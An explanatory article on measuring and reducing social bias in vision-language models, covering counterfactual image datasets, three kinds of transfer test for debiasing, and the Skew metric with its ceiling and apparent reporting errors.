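# Does debiasing a vision-language model on one set of counterfactual images reduce its bias elsewhere?

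## Social bias in vision-language models and the three tests of transfer

Vision-language models are AI systems that process images and text together. People use them to search photo collections, caption pictures and answer questions about images. The models also link social groups to particular roles and traits, such as the well-documented link between women and nursing. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this link with pictures of people in medical scrubs. They used an image generator to make four versions of the same scene, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Nothing in the scene shows whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. When asked to choose, all four models in the study tended to answer "doctor" for the men and "nurse" for the women.

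The scrubs scene was one of 20 ambiguous workplace scenes. The models tended to identify a man wearing a headset as a system administrator and a woman wearing one as a receptionist. In a restaurant, they tended to identify the man as the manager and the woman as the server. Fraser and Kiritchenko scored each answer +1 for the male-dominated job, −1 for the female-dominated one and 0 for a refusal or any other reply, then averaged each model's 120 answers about men and 120 about women separately. The gap between the two averages was statistically significant in every model. Results for a single scene are much weaker evidence, since each model gave only six answers per gender about it.

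An unbiased model could decline to choose between doctor and nurse, or choose at random. It could also favour one job because of some cue in the picture, as long as it favoured that job equally for all four people.

Those four models date from 2023, but newer models are also biased. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that many newer models refuse direct questions about a pictured person, which hid their bias from older tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, refused between 81% and 100% of sampled prompts from four existing bias benchmarks. So the researchers attached a face photograph as if it were the user's own and asked for a story about an imaginary person. All 20 models they tested wrote different stories for different users, with mechanics appearing more often for men and nurses for women. On a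 scale where 0 means no gender difference in the characters, scores ranged from about 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to 48 for one of the open models.

### Two kinds of model, two forms of bias

A *contrastive model* scores how well an image and a text match. CLIP is the best-known example. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another turns the text into a list of the same length, and the score measures how close the two lists are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. To search a photo collection, the software scores every photo against the query and returns the top few. To classify a photo, it compares the photo with several candidate texts and picks the closest.

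Bias in a vision-language model appears as lopsided retrieval. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of healthcare roles, counts a model as biased on a role if its top results for that role come disproportionately from the stereotyped group. In *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) searched generated images of doctors of six races and two genders, using a query for "doctor" that mentioned neither race nor gender. Two contrastive models, SLIP and ALIP, strongly favoured men. SLIP returned mostly white men, while ALIP favoured Indian and Middle Eastern men. CLIP returned women of most races in equal proportion, but the only male doctors it returned were white, a pattern that a count by gender alone would have missed.

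A *multimodal language model*, such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL, takes an image and a question and writes an answer word by word. It has an image encoder, often the one from CLIP, and a connecting module that converts image features into a form its large language model can use. In these models, bias appears as skewed answers. In *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues asked LLaVA-7B how many nurses were in a photo of two nurses. The model reported one female nurse, with 96% confidence.

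Where the model's probabilities are available, the lopsidedness can be measured more finely than by counting answers. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderBias-VL*, showed models pairs of images that differ in the person's gender and offered two occupations to choose from, such as chief executive and executive secretary. For each occupation they computed the average of

P(occupation | image of a man) − P(occupation | image of a woman).

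A positive value means the model associates the occupation with men, and a negative value means it associates the occupation with women. This measure detects bias too small to change the model's answer.

Cheng and colleagues point out that contrastive models learn by matching images to texts, while multimodal language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, so debiasing methods that act on the matching scores do not carry over directly. Evidence about one kind of model is at best suggestive about the other.

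### Attributes, concepts and counterfactual images

Research on social bias in vision-language models distinguishes social attributes from social concepts. A *social attribute* is a perceived group trait, such as race, gender or age, and in some datasets a physical characteristic. It is called perceived because the labels record how an annotator or a model interprets the image, not the identity of anyone shown. A *social concept* is a role or quality attached to the person, such as nurse, pleasant or good student. Cheng and colleagues use 18 concepts in three groups. The personality group contains compassionate, belligerent, authority, pleasant and unpleasant. The education group has seven concepts, including university, science, good student and bad student. The responsibility group covers roles and activities such as career, family and earning money. A social bias is a link between an attribute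 and a concept that a vision-language model relies on when the attribute is not evidence for the concept.

In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) treat such links as spurious correlations. A model trained on captioned images learns whatever helps it predict the captions. If most of the nurses in the data are women, a person's gender helps predict the word "nurse", so the model learns to use gender as a shortcut.

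For example, a hypothetical training set might contain 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 doctors, 30 of them women. In this set, 75% of the women are nurses, compared with 12.5% of the men. A model that took the shortcut of using only gender, answering "nurse" for every woman and "doctor" for every man, would be right 160 times out of 200.

If each picture is now remade in two versions, one with a man and one with a woman, and both keep the original label, the set has 400 images in which half the women and half the men are nurses. Guessing the label from gender is then right exactly half the time. Gender no longer predicts the label, so anything that does must be elsewhere in the picture, such as the uniform, the instruments or the posture.

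Images built this way form a *counterfactual set*, in which versions of the same scene and concept are meant to differ only in social attributes. The set also lets training target the bias more directly than the overall balance does. If a model answers "nurse" for the woman and "doctor" for the man in two versions of one scene, at least one answer must be wrong, because the correct label is the same. Training penalises the wrong answer, and the penalty shrinks as the two answers converge on the right one.

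This reasoning requires the rest of the picture to stay the same, and image generators do not guarantee that. Howard and colleagues note that changing "Hispanic female" to "Asian male" in a request for a picture of a doctor can alter the background too. If a model then responded differently to the two pictures, nobody could tell whether the person or the background was the cause. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, edited only the faces in real photographs of people at work, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess each person's salary bracket. The gender differences in its answers were roughly half as large as on a benchmark of ordinary photographs, where clothes and settings vary along with the person. The comparison is loose, since the two sets show different photographs, but it suggests that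 part of what looks like a response to gender in ordinary photographs is a response to the setting. Even with everything but the face held fixed, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models still put men in higher salary brackets than women.

Developers apply counterfactual images through *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Debiasing* is any procedure meant to lower a model's social bias. Cheng and colleagues sensibly use the word interchangeably with "bias reduction", since a debiased model has less bias than before on some measure but may still have a lot.

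The case for counterfactual fine-tuning is reasonable but incomplete. Before fine-tuning begins, the model has already learned the biased correlation from a far larger body of data. Training on balanced images stops rewarding the model for relying on that correlation but doesn't necessarily erase it, so a short course of training may leave much of it in place.

The second gap is whether debiasing extends to traits the training images don't cover. In a set of personality images, gender does not predict who is pleasant or belligerent, but the images contain no information about who is a good student. A model trained on them could learn that a person's group is no guide to what the person is like, or only that it is no guide to the five personality words in the set. Both lessons fit the training images equally well, so success on more images of the same kind would not show which one the model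 learned.

### Three tests of how far the effect reaches

Researchers separate the possibilities by changing the test data. The supplement to an earlier version of the Cheng paper, *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes intra-subset, cross-subset and cross-dataset evaluations. To run all three, a developer could measure a multimodal language model's bias, fine-tune the model on the personality images of a counterfactual dataset, and then measure its bias again on three test sets.

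| Test | Images used for testing | What is new to the model | What a fall in bias would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-subset | Personality images held out from training | The individual pictures | The training worked on the concepts it covered |
| Cross-subset | Education images from the same dataset | The pictures and the concepts | The effect reaches concepts the training left out |
| Cross-dataset | Images from a separately built dataset | The pictures, their source and usually the concepts | The effect survives outside the dataset that produced it |

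The *intra-subset test* is the easiest to pass. It uses new faces, but the five personality words are the ones the model trained on, and the pictures come from the same generator and similar prompts. A fall in bias here rules out the possibility that the model only memorised its training pictures. If bias does not fall, the training did not work on the task it was designed for, and a fall in bias elsewhere would need another explanation.

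In the *cross-subset test*, the developer keeps the dataset but changes the concepts. After the model has learned that gender does not predict "pleasant", the developer checks whether gender also has less influence on "good student". The education and personality pictures come from the same generator and look broadly similar, so a failure suggests that the model learned only the narrow lesson, dropping particular links while still judging by group. Success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have learned to ignore the group only in pictures with this dataset's synthetic look.

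The *cross-dataset test* addresses that doubt. The developer might use SocialCounterfactuals, a synthetic dataset about occupations, or FairFace, a collection of real face photos. A fall in bias on either would be the best evidence from the three tests that the training changed how the model treats people in general. A failure is hard to interpret, though, because the test usually changes several things at once. Moving from synthetic personality scenes to real faces with occupation labels changes the concepts, the image style and the amount of context around the person, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which change mattered. FairFace also has no concept labels, so Cheng and colleagues borrow the occupations from SocialCounterfactuals.

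Each test compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, on the same test images. Bias can start at very different levels in different models, or in one model on different test sets, and a low score after training means little if the score was already low. Fine-tuning can also lower bias on personality while raising it on education, which an intra-subset test would not reveal.

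For a developer, the last two tests matter more than the first because no training set covers every stereotype a model will meet in use. Xiao and colleagues looked only at gender and occupation, and paired 177 occupations into 486 stereotyped pairs. Race, age, personality and schooling each add more stereotypes, as do combinations such as race with gender. In *BendVLM*, Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this as a problem of open-set queries. For example, someone types "a photo of a nurse" into an image search, but the developer could not have known beforehand that "nurse" would be a concept of interest.

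Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and corrects each query as it arrives, adjusting the query's list of numbers until it is equally close to relevant images of each group. Developers don't have to predict which concepts will come up, but the method needs extra computation for every query and a reference collection of images labelled by group. A developer who fine-tunes the model instead makes the correction once, on a few concepts, and relies on it to hold for all the others.

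## Building the counterfactual datasets and dividing them into subsets

To test whether a correction made on a few concepts holds for others, researchers need training images in which only the person changes, and test images that differ from the training images in a known way. Two synthetic datasets, SocialCounterfactuals and CMSC, provide most of the training and test images. Researchers also test on three collections of real photographs, FairFace, PATA and VisoGender. All five datasets have flaws or gaps that limit what a transfer test can show.

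### SocialCounterfactuals

Howard and colleagues started from captions that each combine a prefix such as "A photo of a", two social attributes and an occupation, as in "A photo of an Asian female doctor". They used 4 prefixes, 260 occupations, 6 races, 2 genders and 5 physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed). Pairing race with gender gives 12 combinations, physical characteristics with gender 10, and physical characteristics with race 30. Applying these 52 combinations to each of the 1,040 pairings of prefix and occupation gives 54,080 captions.

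The images come from Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. It begins with random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided by the caption, until a picture remains. Changing a word in the caption can change the background too, even when both pictures start from the same noise. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) reused the noise from a picture of a lemon cake but asked for another kind of cake, and the whole composition changed.

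Their remedy, Prompt-to-Prompt, changes how the generator connects words to parts of the picture, a process called cross-attention. At each step the generator computes a weight M_ij for how strongly word j of the caption influences position i of the unfinished picture. It gets the weights by comparing numbers computed from the picture (queries, Q) with numbers computed from the words (keys, K):

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

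Here d is the length of the lists it compares, and softmax turns the scores at each position into weights that add up to 1. The values V are another set of numbers, which represent what each word contributes. The result, MV, is the average of these contributions at each position, weighted by M.

To swap a word, the method generates both pictures in parallel from the same noise. The second run uses the attention weights from the first run but the values from the new caption. Roughly, the weights determine where each word affects the picture, and the values determine what it adds there. "Asian" then affects the region that "white" shaped in the first picture, while the desk, the window and the pose stay more or less where they were.

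The two pictures match only approximately. Hertz and colleagues found that if the method reuses none of the first picture's weights, nothing in that picture is sure to appear in the second. If it reuses them at every step, the match is closer, but the second picture may not follow its own caption. In one case, a requested car came out as a bicycle. Because the layout forms in the early steps, the method can reuse the weights there and stop later.

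The right amount of borrowing varies from edit to edit, so Howard and colleagues sampled widely. They extended the method to generate a whole set at once, such as all 12 versions for race and gender. For each set of captions they made 100 candidates, choosing the share of steps with borrowed weights at random between 10% and 90%. The result was 5,408,000 images in 312,000 candidate sets, which then went through three filters:

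- **Similarity.** Each image needs a CLIP similarity of at least 0.2 with its caption, and so does each pair of images within a set. This filter removed 93% of the sets.
- **Safety.** A classifier for images that are "not safe for work" removed about 1% of the remainder.
- **Detectability.** CLIP must be able to recognise the intended attributes. For gender, the filter compares each image with "a male person" and "a female person" and checks whether the right text matches better. A set survives if enough of its images pass, and the researchers labelled 100 sets by hand for each pair of attribute types to decide how many is enough.

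After filtering, 13,824 sets remained, containing 170,832 image-text pairs and covering 158 of the 260 occupations. The pairs are divided into three segments: 95,232 for race and gender, 50,520 for physical characteristics and gender, and 25,080 for physical characteristics and race.

Howard and colleagues checked the quality of 1,200 race-and-gender images from before they applied the detectability filter. They judged 90.8% accurate and could not tell the person's gender in another 5.2%, typically because the person faced away. The generator failed to produce a woman in 12% of the images meant to show Middle Eastern women, compared with 1% to 5% for other races. The detectability filter raised overall accuracy to 97.5%.

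Those are good figures, but the check covered only whether each image showed the race, gender and occupation in its caption, not whether the rest of the scene stayed the same across a set. It also left out the other two segments, where the detectability filter was looser. A race-and-gender set needed a recognisable gender in all 12 images and a recognisable race in at least 9. A set for physical characteristics and race needed a recognisable physical characteristic in only 8 of its 30 images, when random guessing among the five characteristics would get 6 right on average. CLIP may just be bad at recognising these traits, and the researchers chose thresholds that agreed with their own labels, but the 97.5% figure still shouldn't be applied to that segment.

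Howard and colleagues looked through the images by occupation and found scenes that changed with race. For "football player", Stable Diffusion drew American football when the person was White, Black or Latino, and soccer when the person was Indian, Asian or Middle Eastern. In pictures of barbers and hairdressers, it often applied the race in the caption to the client instead of the worker. Neither Prompt-to-Prompt nor the filters reliably prevent such errors.

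Filtering with CLIP creates another difficulty, because CLIP is also one of the models that researchers debias with this dataset. The filter removes sets in which CLIP cannot recognise race or gender well enough, so they are missing from both the training and test images. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may introduce bias from CLIP, but argue that it makes the images more accurate and that people could not check more than five million images by hand.

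The dataset covers only occupations. The researchers had also generated images for 63 personality traits, using captions such as "A helpful white man", but dropped them because Stable Diffusion depicted the traits poorly. They gave up on religion as an attribute because the generator drew Christians, atheists and agnostics almost identically and, where it did distinguish religions, did so mainly by race.

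### CMSC

Cheng and colleagues built CMSC, the Counterfactual dataset with Multiple Social Concepts, to cover more than occupations. Of its 18 concepts, five relate to personality, six to responsibility and seven to education. The responsibility group also includes chef working, tool user and weapon user, and the education group also includes middle school, high school and arts. Each image shows a person of one of two genders, two ages and seven races, which makes 28 combinations per concept.

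A caption like "a helpful white man" gives an image generator little visual detail, so Cheng and colleagues wrote a longer description for each concept. The one for arts describes a casually dressed person in a cosy study or library, surrounded by books and artworks. They gave these descriptions to SDXL, a larger and later version of Stable Diffusion, and generated 100 images for each of the four combinations of gender and age. This produced 7,200 base images across 18 concepts. They then used Prompt-to-Prompt to create versions of each image for the seven races.

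The researchers used CLIP to remove images that did not match their descriptions, and three experts voted to remove unsafe or low-quality ones. If the images for one attribute were poor, they discarded the whole set. They also removed surplus images of concepts and groups that SDXL generated well, to keep the dataset balanced. They started with more than 50,000 images for the test set and kept 12,019. A similar process produced 48,134 training images.

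The number of distinct scenes is much smaller. The test total is exactly 7 × 1,717. If the test set consists of 1,717 complete sets of seven races, it has about 95 scenes per concept, or 24 for each combination of gender and age. The seven versions of a scene are not independent evidence about a model's gender or age bias.

Cheng and colleagues report that CMSC looks more like real photographs than SocialCounterfactuals does. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two image collections and is lower when they match more closely. CMSC scored 24.35 and SocialCounterfactuals scored 27.17. But the score depends on what the pictures show as well as on how real they look. Howard and colleagues compared three datasets with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, and their synthetic images scored lower (106.83) than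 the real photographs in PATA (116.29) and VisoGender (130.44). CMSC's slightly lower score is therefore poor evidence that it will prepare a model better for real photographs.

### Flaws in CMSC that affect transfer

CMSC holds the scene fixed only across race. Prompt-to-Prompt links the seven racial versions of an image, but the versions for gender and age come from separate runs of the generator, so a young woman and an old man labelled "arts" may differ in room, pose and lighting. In SocialCounterfactuals, Prompt-to-Prompt links every image in a set, including those that differ in gender.

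CMSC is balanced for gender and age, but it has no matched pairs for them. If a model gives different answers for a man and a woman, the difference could come from the room in the image. Averaging over many images removes chance differences between scenes, but not systematic ones. For example, if SDXL tended to generate men in larger offices than women, adding more images would not remove that difference.

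The prompts add further differences. For three education concepts, Cheng and colleagues wrote separate descriptions for young and old people. The young "university" person is about 21 and sits on a campus lawn with a laptop and books. The prompt for the older one describes a person in their 60s with thinning grey hair, worn-out clothing and "rough, calloused hands", and doesn't mention education.

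This looks like a copying error. In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues gave the older "university" person the same description as the older "middle school" person, including the words "education limited to middle school". For the published version, they rewrote the middle-school prompt and removed those words from the university prompt, but kept its description of the clothes and hands.

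The error matters because education is one of the three groups used to test transfer. A reasonable viewer of such a picture would be more likely to choose "middle school" than "university", and a model that does the same gets a higher measured age bias. Training on more of these pictures could teach the model to answer "university", which would lower its bias score without making it fairer to older people elsewhere.

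It is also unclear which prompts produced the images. The two versions of the paper word the prompts for many concepts differently, yet they report the same numbers of images and the same bias scores for the original models. The earlier prompts put pleasant people in a sunny park and unpleasant people in a dimly lit room, while the later ones specify settings without stereotypes. If the images come from the earlier prompts, a model could often tell the two concepts apart by the lighting. Several prompts in both versions also use "him" or "his" regardless of the person's gender, which could make some images of women less clear.

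Cheng and colleagues respond to the concern that SDXL passes its own biases on to the dataset. They write that SDXL might draw 90 female nurses for every 10 male ones, but that filtering balances the numbers and detailed prompts limit stereotyped content within each picture. Other associations, such as one between boxing gloves and belligerence, are outside the scope of their study. They argue that these don't affect the results because, for a given concept, only the person's race, age and gender vary, while all other elements "remain identical".

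Filtering does deal with the unequal numbers. But the claim about identical elements conflicts with their own description of how they made the gender and age versions, and with the separate prompts for young and old people. The claim is closest to true for race, although the football pictures in SocialCounterfactuals show that Prompt-to-Prompt can fail for race too.

The two synthetic datasets are also built in similar ways. Both use generators from the Stable Diffusion family, Prompt-to-Prompt, and CLIP as a filter. If training on CMSC makes a model less biased on SocialCounterfactuals, the debiasing has generalized to new concepts, but perhaps not to a very different kind of image, so real photographs are a harder test.

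### Three collections of real photographs

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) assembled *FairFace*, a dataset of 108,501 face photographs, mostly from Flickr, because white faces dominated earlier collections. They first labelled a random sample of 7,125 faces and used it to estimate the racial mix of the photographs from each country. They then adjusted how many images they took from each, and stopped taking photographs from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and the researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed. CMSC uses FairFace's seven race groups.

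FairFace is balanced by race but not by every combination of attributes. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merged FairFace's nine age groups into five and found uneven numbers across combinations of race and age. Researchers also define "young" differently. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, young means under 20, which would exclude CMSC's young university students. A change in age bias between two datasets may partly reflect these differences.

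The larger problem is the missing concept labels, so Cheng and colleagues tested models on FairFace with occupations taken from elsewhere. Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023) criticise such tests in *DeAR*, arguing that a cropped face gives a model no context, so any association with a caption is "incidental at best".

Their criticism is right about accuracy, since a face alone can't show whether someone is a nurse, but it is weaker against a test of bias. If nothing in the picture indicates a job, an unbiased model has no reason to assign nursing to women more often than to men. FairFace can therefore reveal stereotyped guessing, but it can't show whether a model still relies on gender when the picture includes better evidence, such as a uniform or a workplace.

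In their supplement, Cheng and colleagues mistakenly call FairFace a counterfactual dataset. None of its faces has a counterpart of another race or gender in the same scene. The faces also differ in expression, lighting and image quality, any of which could influence a model's answer.

Seth and colleagues built PATA (Protected Attribute Tag Association) to provide the missing context. It has 4,934 photographs from the web, organised into 24 scenes and labelled by gender, age (young or old) and five racial groups. The researchers wrote positive and negative captions for each scene and attribute. For example, "Photo of a law-abiding citizen" should match people of every race equally well. Captions like this one cover more than occupations, although Cheng and colleagues list PATA as a dataset about occupations. The photographs within a scene still show different people in different places, so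 PATA does not hold the context fixed.

*VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) balances gender within each occupation. Its 690 photographs cover 23 occupations. Each occupation has ten pictures of a worker alone, five of men and five of women, and twenty of a worker with someone else, such as a doctor with a patient. The two-person pictures include five for each of the four gender combinations. When a contrastive model searches them for "the doctor and their patient", a gender imbalance in the results cannot come from unequal numbers of men and women in the collection.

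To keep this balance, Hall and colleagues left out occupations for which they couldn't find enough suitable photographs, such as five of a female plumber with a male client, so some strongly stereotyped jobs are probably missing. The dataset is also small and has only gender labels, so it is better for detecting an average change across occupations than for studying any one of them.

| Dataset | Images | Type | Social attributes | Social concepts | Scene held fixed across |
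|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals | 170,832 | Synthetic | Race, gender and physical characteristics, two at a time | 158 occupations | Both attributes, approximately |
| CMSC | 60,153 | Synthetic | Race, gender, age | 18 concepts in three groups | Race only, approximately |
| FairFace | 108,501 | Real, cropped faces | Race, gender, age | None | Nothing |
| PATA | 4,934 | Real, with context | Race, gender, age | Positive and negative captions for 24 scenes | Nothing |
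| VisoGender | 690 | Real, with context | Gender | 23 occupations | Nothing |

### Ways to split a benchmark

Researchers can divide a dataset by concept group, occupation or attribute pair. The choice determines what is new to the model at test time.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tune a model on one of CMSC's three concept groups and test it on all three, which gives the intra-subset and cross-subset tests described earlier. For each image, the model chooses from a list of the concepts being tested, so the number of possible answers varies from five for personality to seven for education.

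The groups overlap somewhat. "Authority" belongs to personality, but its earlier prompt describes someone in a formal uniform in a place such as an office or courtroom, which is close to the "career" images in the responsibility group. "Science" belongs to education, but its images show a person working in a laboratory. These similarities could partly explain a fall in bias on another group, so results for each concept would be more informative than a group average. The groups also differ in size. If the training images are spread evenly over the concepts, personality has about 13,400 images and education about 18,700, which could give education an advantage as a training set.

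Howard and colleagues held out 20% of the occupations in SocialCounterfactuals for testing and trained on the rest. If bias falls on the held-out occupations, the effect extends to job titles the model did not train on. But some of the 158 occupations are near-synonyms, such as "lawyer" and "attorney", "doctor" and "physician", and "CEO" and "chief executive officer". Unless the split keeps such pairs together, the model can train on one title and be tested on the other.

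Images of different occupations can look alike. Howard and colleagues found that accountants, economists, bankers and engineers all appeared as people in formal clothes, and that many medical specialists looked like generic doctors. They argue that this has little effect on bias measurements because they score each occupation separately. But the similarity makes transfer easier, since an occupation left out of training may look just like one that was included. Holding out all medical occupations together, for example, would be a stricter test.

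Cheng and colleagues also use this dataset for training. They report following the original setup and holding out 20% of the dataset, which could mean 20% of the occupations or 20% of the images. If they split by image, the same occupations would appear in training and testing, and their test would be intra-subset.

SocialCounterfactuals is divided into three segments by attribute pair. Howard and colleagues trained a separate model on each segment and tested it on held-out occupations from the same segment. They did not use the segments to test whether training on some attributes reduces bias on others, although this would be possible.

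Any two segments share an attribute, which complicates testing across them. Suppose a developer trains a model on race and gender, then tests it on physical characteristics and gender. A lower combined bias score could come entirely from a reduction in gender bias, which the training covered. The developer would need to measure bias on physical characteristics separately, for example by comparing old and young people of the same gender. The race-and-gender segment is also almost four times as large as the segment for physical characteristics and race, so a comparison of their training effects should use equal numbers of images.

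CMSC allows a different version of this test because every image has labels for race, gender and age. A developer could train on the sets that vary only in race, which are suitable because their scenes match, and then measure gender and age bias. However, CMSC's images would not be suitable for measuring those biases, because men and women appear in different scenes, as do young and old people. SocialCounterfactuals would be better for the gender test, since its race-and-gender sets show men and women in roughly the same scene.

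## Measuring bias with Skew, and what the score can hide

The two main studies of training on counterfactual images both measure bias before and after training with *Skew*, which compares a group's share of a set of images with the share it would have if the model treated every group alike. Howard and colleagues apply it to the search results of contrastive models, and Cheng and colleagues apply it to the answers of multimodal language models. Skew is easy to misread, and some published values are higher than the formula allows.

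### Skew in search results

Howard and colleagues took the score from a 2019 study of candidate search on LinkedIn by Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi. The researcher gives a contrastive model a query q that mentions no social attribute, such as "a construction worker", and looks at the K images it ranks highest. For a group g,

Skew_g@K(q) = ln(share of g among the top K images / desired share of g)

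Zero means that the group appears as often as it should. A group with twice its desired share has a Skew of ln 2 = 0.69, and a group with half its desired share has a Skew of −0.69. (The papers write "log" without giving a base, which usually means the natural logarithm, ln.) Two summary scores then pick out the extremes:

MaxSkew@K(q) = the highest Skew_g@K(q) over all groups g

MinSkew@K(q) = the lowest Skew_g@K(q) over all groups g

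Howard and colleagues use only MaxSkew, averaged over occupations. For each occupation, they search only images of that occupation, so every result is correct and only the order can be biased. They set K to the number of groups, which is 12 for race and gender, so a perfectly even result contains one image from each group.

With so few results, some groups are usually missing. For example, CLIP's top 12 images for "doctor" included no Black women. A missing group's share is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so MinSkew would be useless in this setup.

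### Skew in answers

A multimodal language model doesn't rank images. Cheng and colleagues instead show it one image at a time and ask it to pick a concept from a list. For an attribute a and a concept c,

Skew_a|c = ln(share of a among images the model labels c / share of a among images whose true label is c)

Suppose a test set contains 100 male and 100 female nurses. A model labels 30 of the men and 90 of the women "nurse", and to keep things simple, it gives that label to no other pictures. Women are then 90 of the 120 people it calls nurses, or 75%, although they are only half of the actual nurses:

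female Skew = ln(0.75 / 0.5) = 0.41

male Skew = ln(0.25 / 0.5) = −0.69

If gender were the only attribute, MaxSkew for "nurse" would be 0.41 and MinSkew would be −0.69. Both are calculated from the same 120 answers, but they differ in size because women have one and a half times their proper share and men have half of theirs.

CMSC has 11 attributes (two genders, two ages and seven races) and 18 concepts, which gives 198 Skew values. For each concept, Cheng and colleagues take the highest and lowest values across the 11 attributes. They average the highest values over the concepts to get one score, and the lowest values to get another. Both scores should be close to zero in a fair model.

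### Why accuracy has to be reported too

Skew measures how evenly a model's labels are spread across groups, not whether the labels are correct. The table compares five hypothetical models on the same 200 nurses.

| Model | Men labelled "nurse" | Women labelled "nurse" | Male Skew | Female Skew | Nurses labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30 | 90 | −0.69 | 0.41 | 60% |
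| Labels every picture correctly | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Guesses at random among five options | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Guesses by gender alone | 20 | 80 | −0.92 | 0.47 | 50% |
| Recognises 90% of nurses, guesses the rest by gender | 92 | 98 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 95% |

A perfect classifier has a Skew of zero, and so, on average, does a random guesser. A fall in Skew after fine-tuning could therefore mean that the model has become much better at the task or that it has stopped giving meaningful answers.

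The last two rows show a less obvious problem. The second model's Skew is more than 90% closer to zero than the first's, but its stereotype is exactly as strong. When either model can't recognize what a picture shows, it labels 80% of women and 20% of men as nurses. The second model usually recognizes the picture, perhaps because it has learned what the generator's nurses look like, so it seldom uses this rule.

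That is still an improvement for nurses in recognisable uniforms, but it would not help with a cropped face or an unfamiliar kind of picture, where the model would go back to guessing by gender. Such a model would do well on the intra-subset test even though training never changed how it treats men and women, and it could fail both of the other tests.

Damaging a model can also improve its Skew score. In their supplement, Cheng and colleagues report raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, for a model called Bunny. Its MinSkew on FairFace improved from −1.07 to −0.86, but its accuracy on TextVQA, a test of questions about text in images, fell from 65.2% to 41.1%. They chose the lower rate.

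In the paper's main results, scores on TextVQA and two other general benchmarks barely change after fine-tuning, so broad damage to the model is unlikely. However, the paper doesn't report how often the model picks the correct concept in the bias test itself, so readers can't tell how much of the fall in Skew came from better labelling.

A brief user study provides weak evidence that labelling did improve. Cheng and colleagues showed people images, each with one answer from the original LLaVA and one from a version fine-tuned with their method, and asked which answer was more appropriate. The fine-tuned version received 85% of the votes. This result supports the method, as they argue, but one would also expect it if the model had learned to tell a tool user from a weapon user.

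Work on contrastive models gives more reason to measure accuracy alongside bias. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* re-examined earlier debiasing methods and found that they often greatly weakened CLIP's ability to match images with texts. Howard and colleagues do report accuracy on separate retrieval and classification tasks, and *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) uses a score called ABLE that combines accuracy with MaxSkew.

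Bias can also be measured using only pictures that have a known right answer. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) does this with Equal Opportunity, which compares how often the model correctly labels members of each group. In the nurse example, the rates are 90% for women and 30% for men, a gap of 60 percentage points. If the model instead labelled only 9 women and 3 men "nurse", the gap would shrink to 6 points, but Skew would stay the same because it depends only on the ratio. A model that guesses at random gets a perfect score on Equal Opportunity, so the paper also reports F1, a measure of classification quality.

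None of this works for FairFace, because its faces have no correct occupation labels. This has the advantage that a fall in Skew can't be the result of better labelling, but it could still be the result of random answers. The best available safeguards are to publish how many faces received each label and to check the same fine-tuned model's accuracy on pictures that have correct answers.

### The ceiling, and scores above it

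No group can make up more than 100% of the images given a label. Skew therefore has a maximum, which depends on the group's reference share:

highest possible Skew = ln(1 / reference share)

On a balanced test set, the maximum Skew for a single concept is ln 2 = 0.69 for two genders, ln 7 = 1.95 for seven races and ln 12 = 2.48 for twelve combinations of race and gender. An average over concepts can't exceed these values.

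The highest possible MaxSkew depends on the number of groups, so scores from tests with different numbers of groups are not comparable. Howard and colleagues found much lower MaxSkew on VisoGender and PATA than on SocialCounterfactuals, and concluded that their own dataset reveals significantly more skew. But VisoGender has only two groups, so its MaxSkew can't exceed 0.69 however biased the model is, and at least part of the difference comes from the number of groups.

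The CMSC results also conflict with this ceiling. The dataset is balanced and its smallest groups are the seven races, so no average MaxSkew should exceed 1.95. Cheng and colleagues report averages above 2 on all three concept groups for two of the four original models, LLaVA-7B and Qwen-VL. The highest is 3.98, for LLaVA-7B on education.

Several possible explanations don't work:

- **A different logarithm.** In base 2 the ceiling would be 2.81, still well below 3.98.
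- **Combined groups.** If the researchers had treated each of the 28 combinations of race, gender and age as a group, the ceiling would be ln 28 = 3.33. Combined groups and base 2 together would allow 3.98, but the paper counts 198 attribute-concept pairs, which is 18 concepts times 11 single attributes.
- **Counts in place of shares.** Suppose they had divided the number of a group's images labelled with a concept by the number that truly belong to it. With seven education concepts of equal size, that ratio couldn't exceed 7, so the ceiling would again be ln 7.
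- **Unequal groups.** A Skew of 3.98 requires a group with less than 2% of a concept's images, whereas each race should have about 14%.

Cheng and colleagues don't explain the figures in the paper or the supplement, and neither links to code that would show how they were calculated. The same original LLaVA-7B has a MaxSkew of only 1.48 on CMSC as a whole. That gap could have a harmless cause, such as a different list of answer options, but changing the options can't raise a score above the ceiling.

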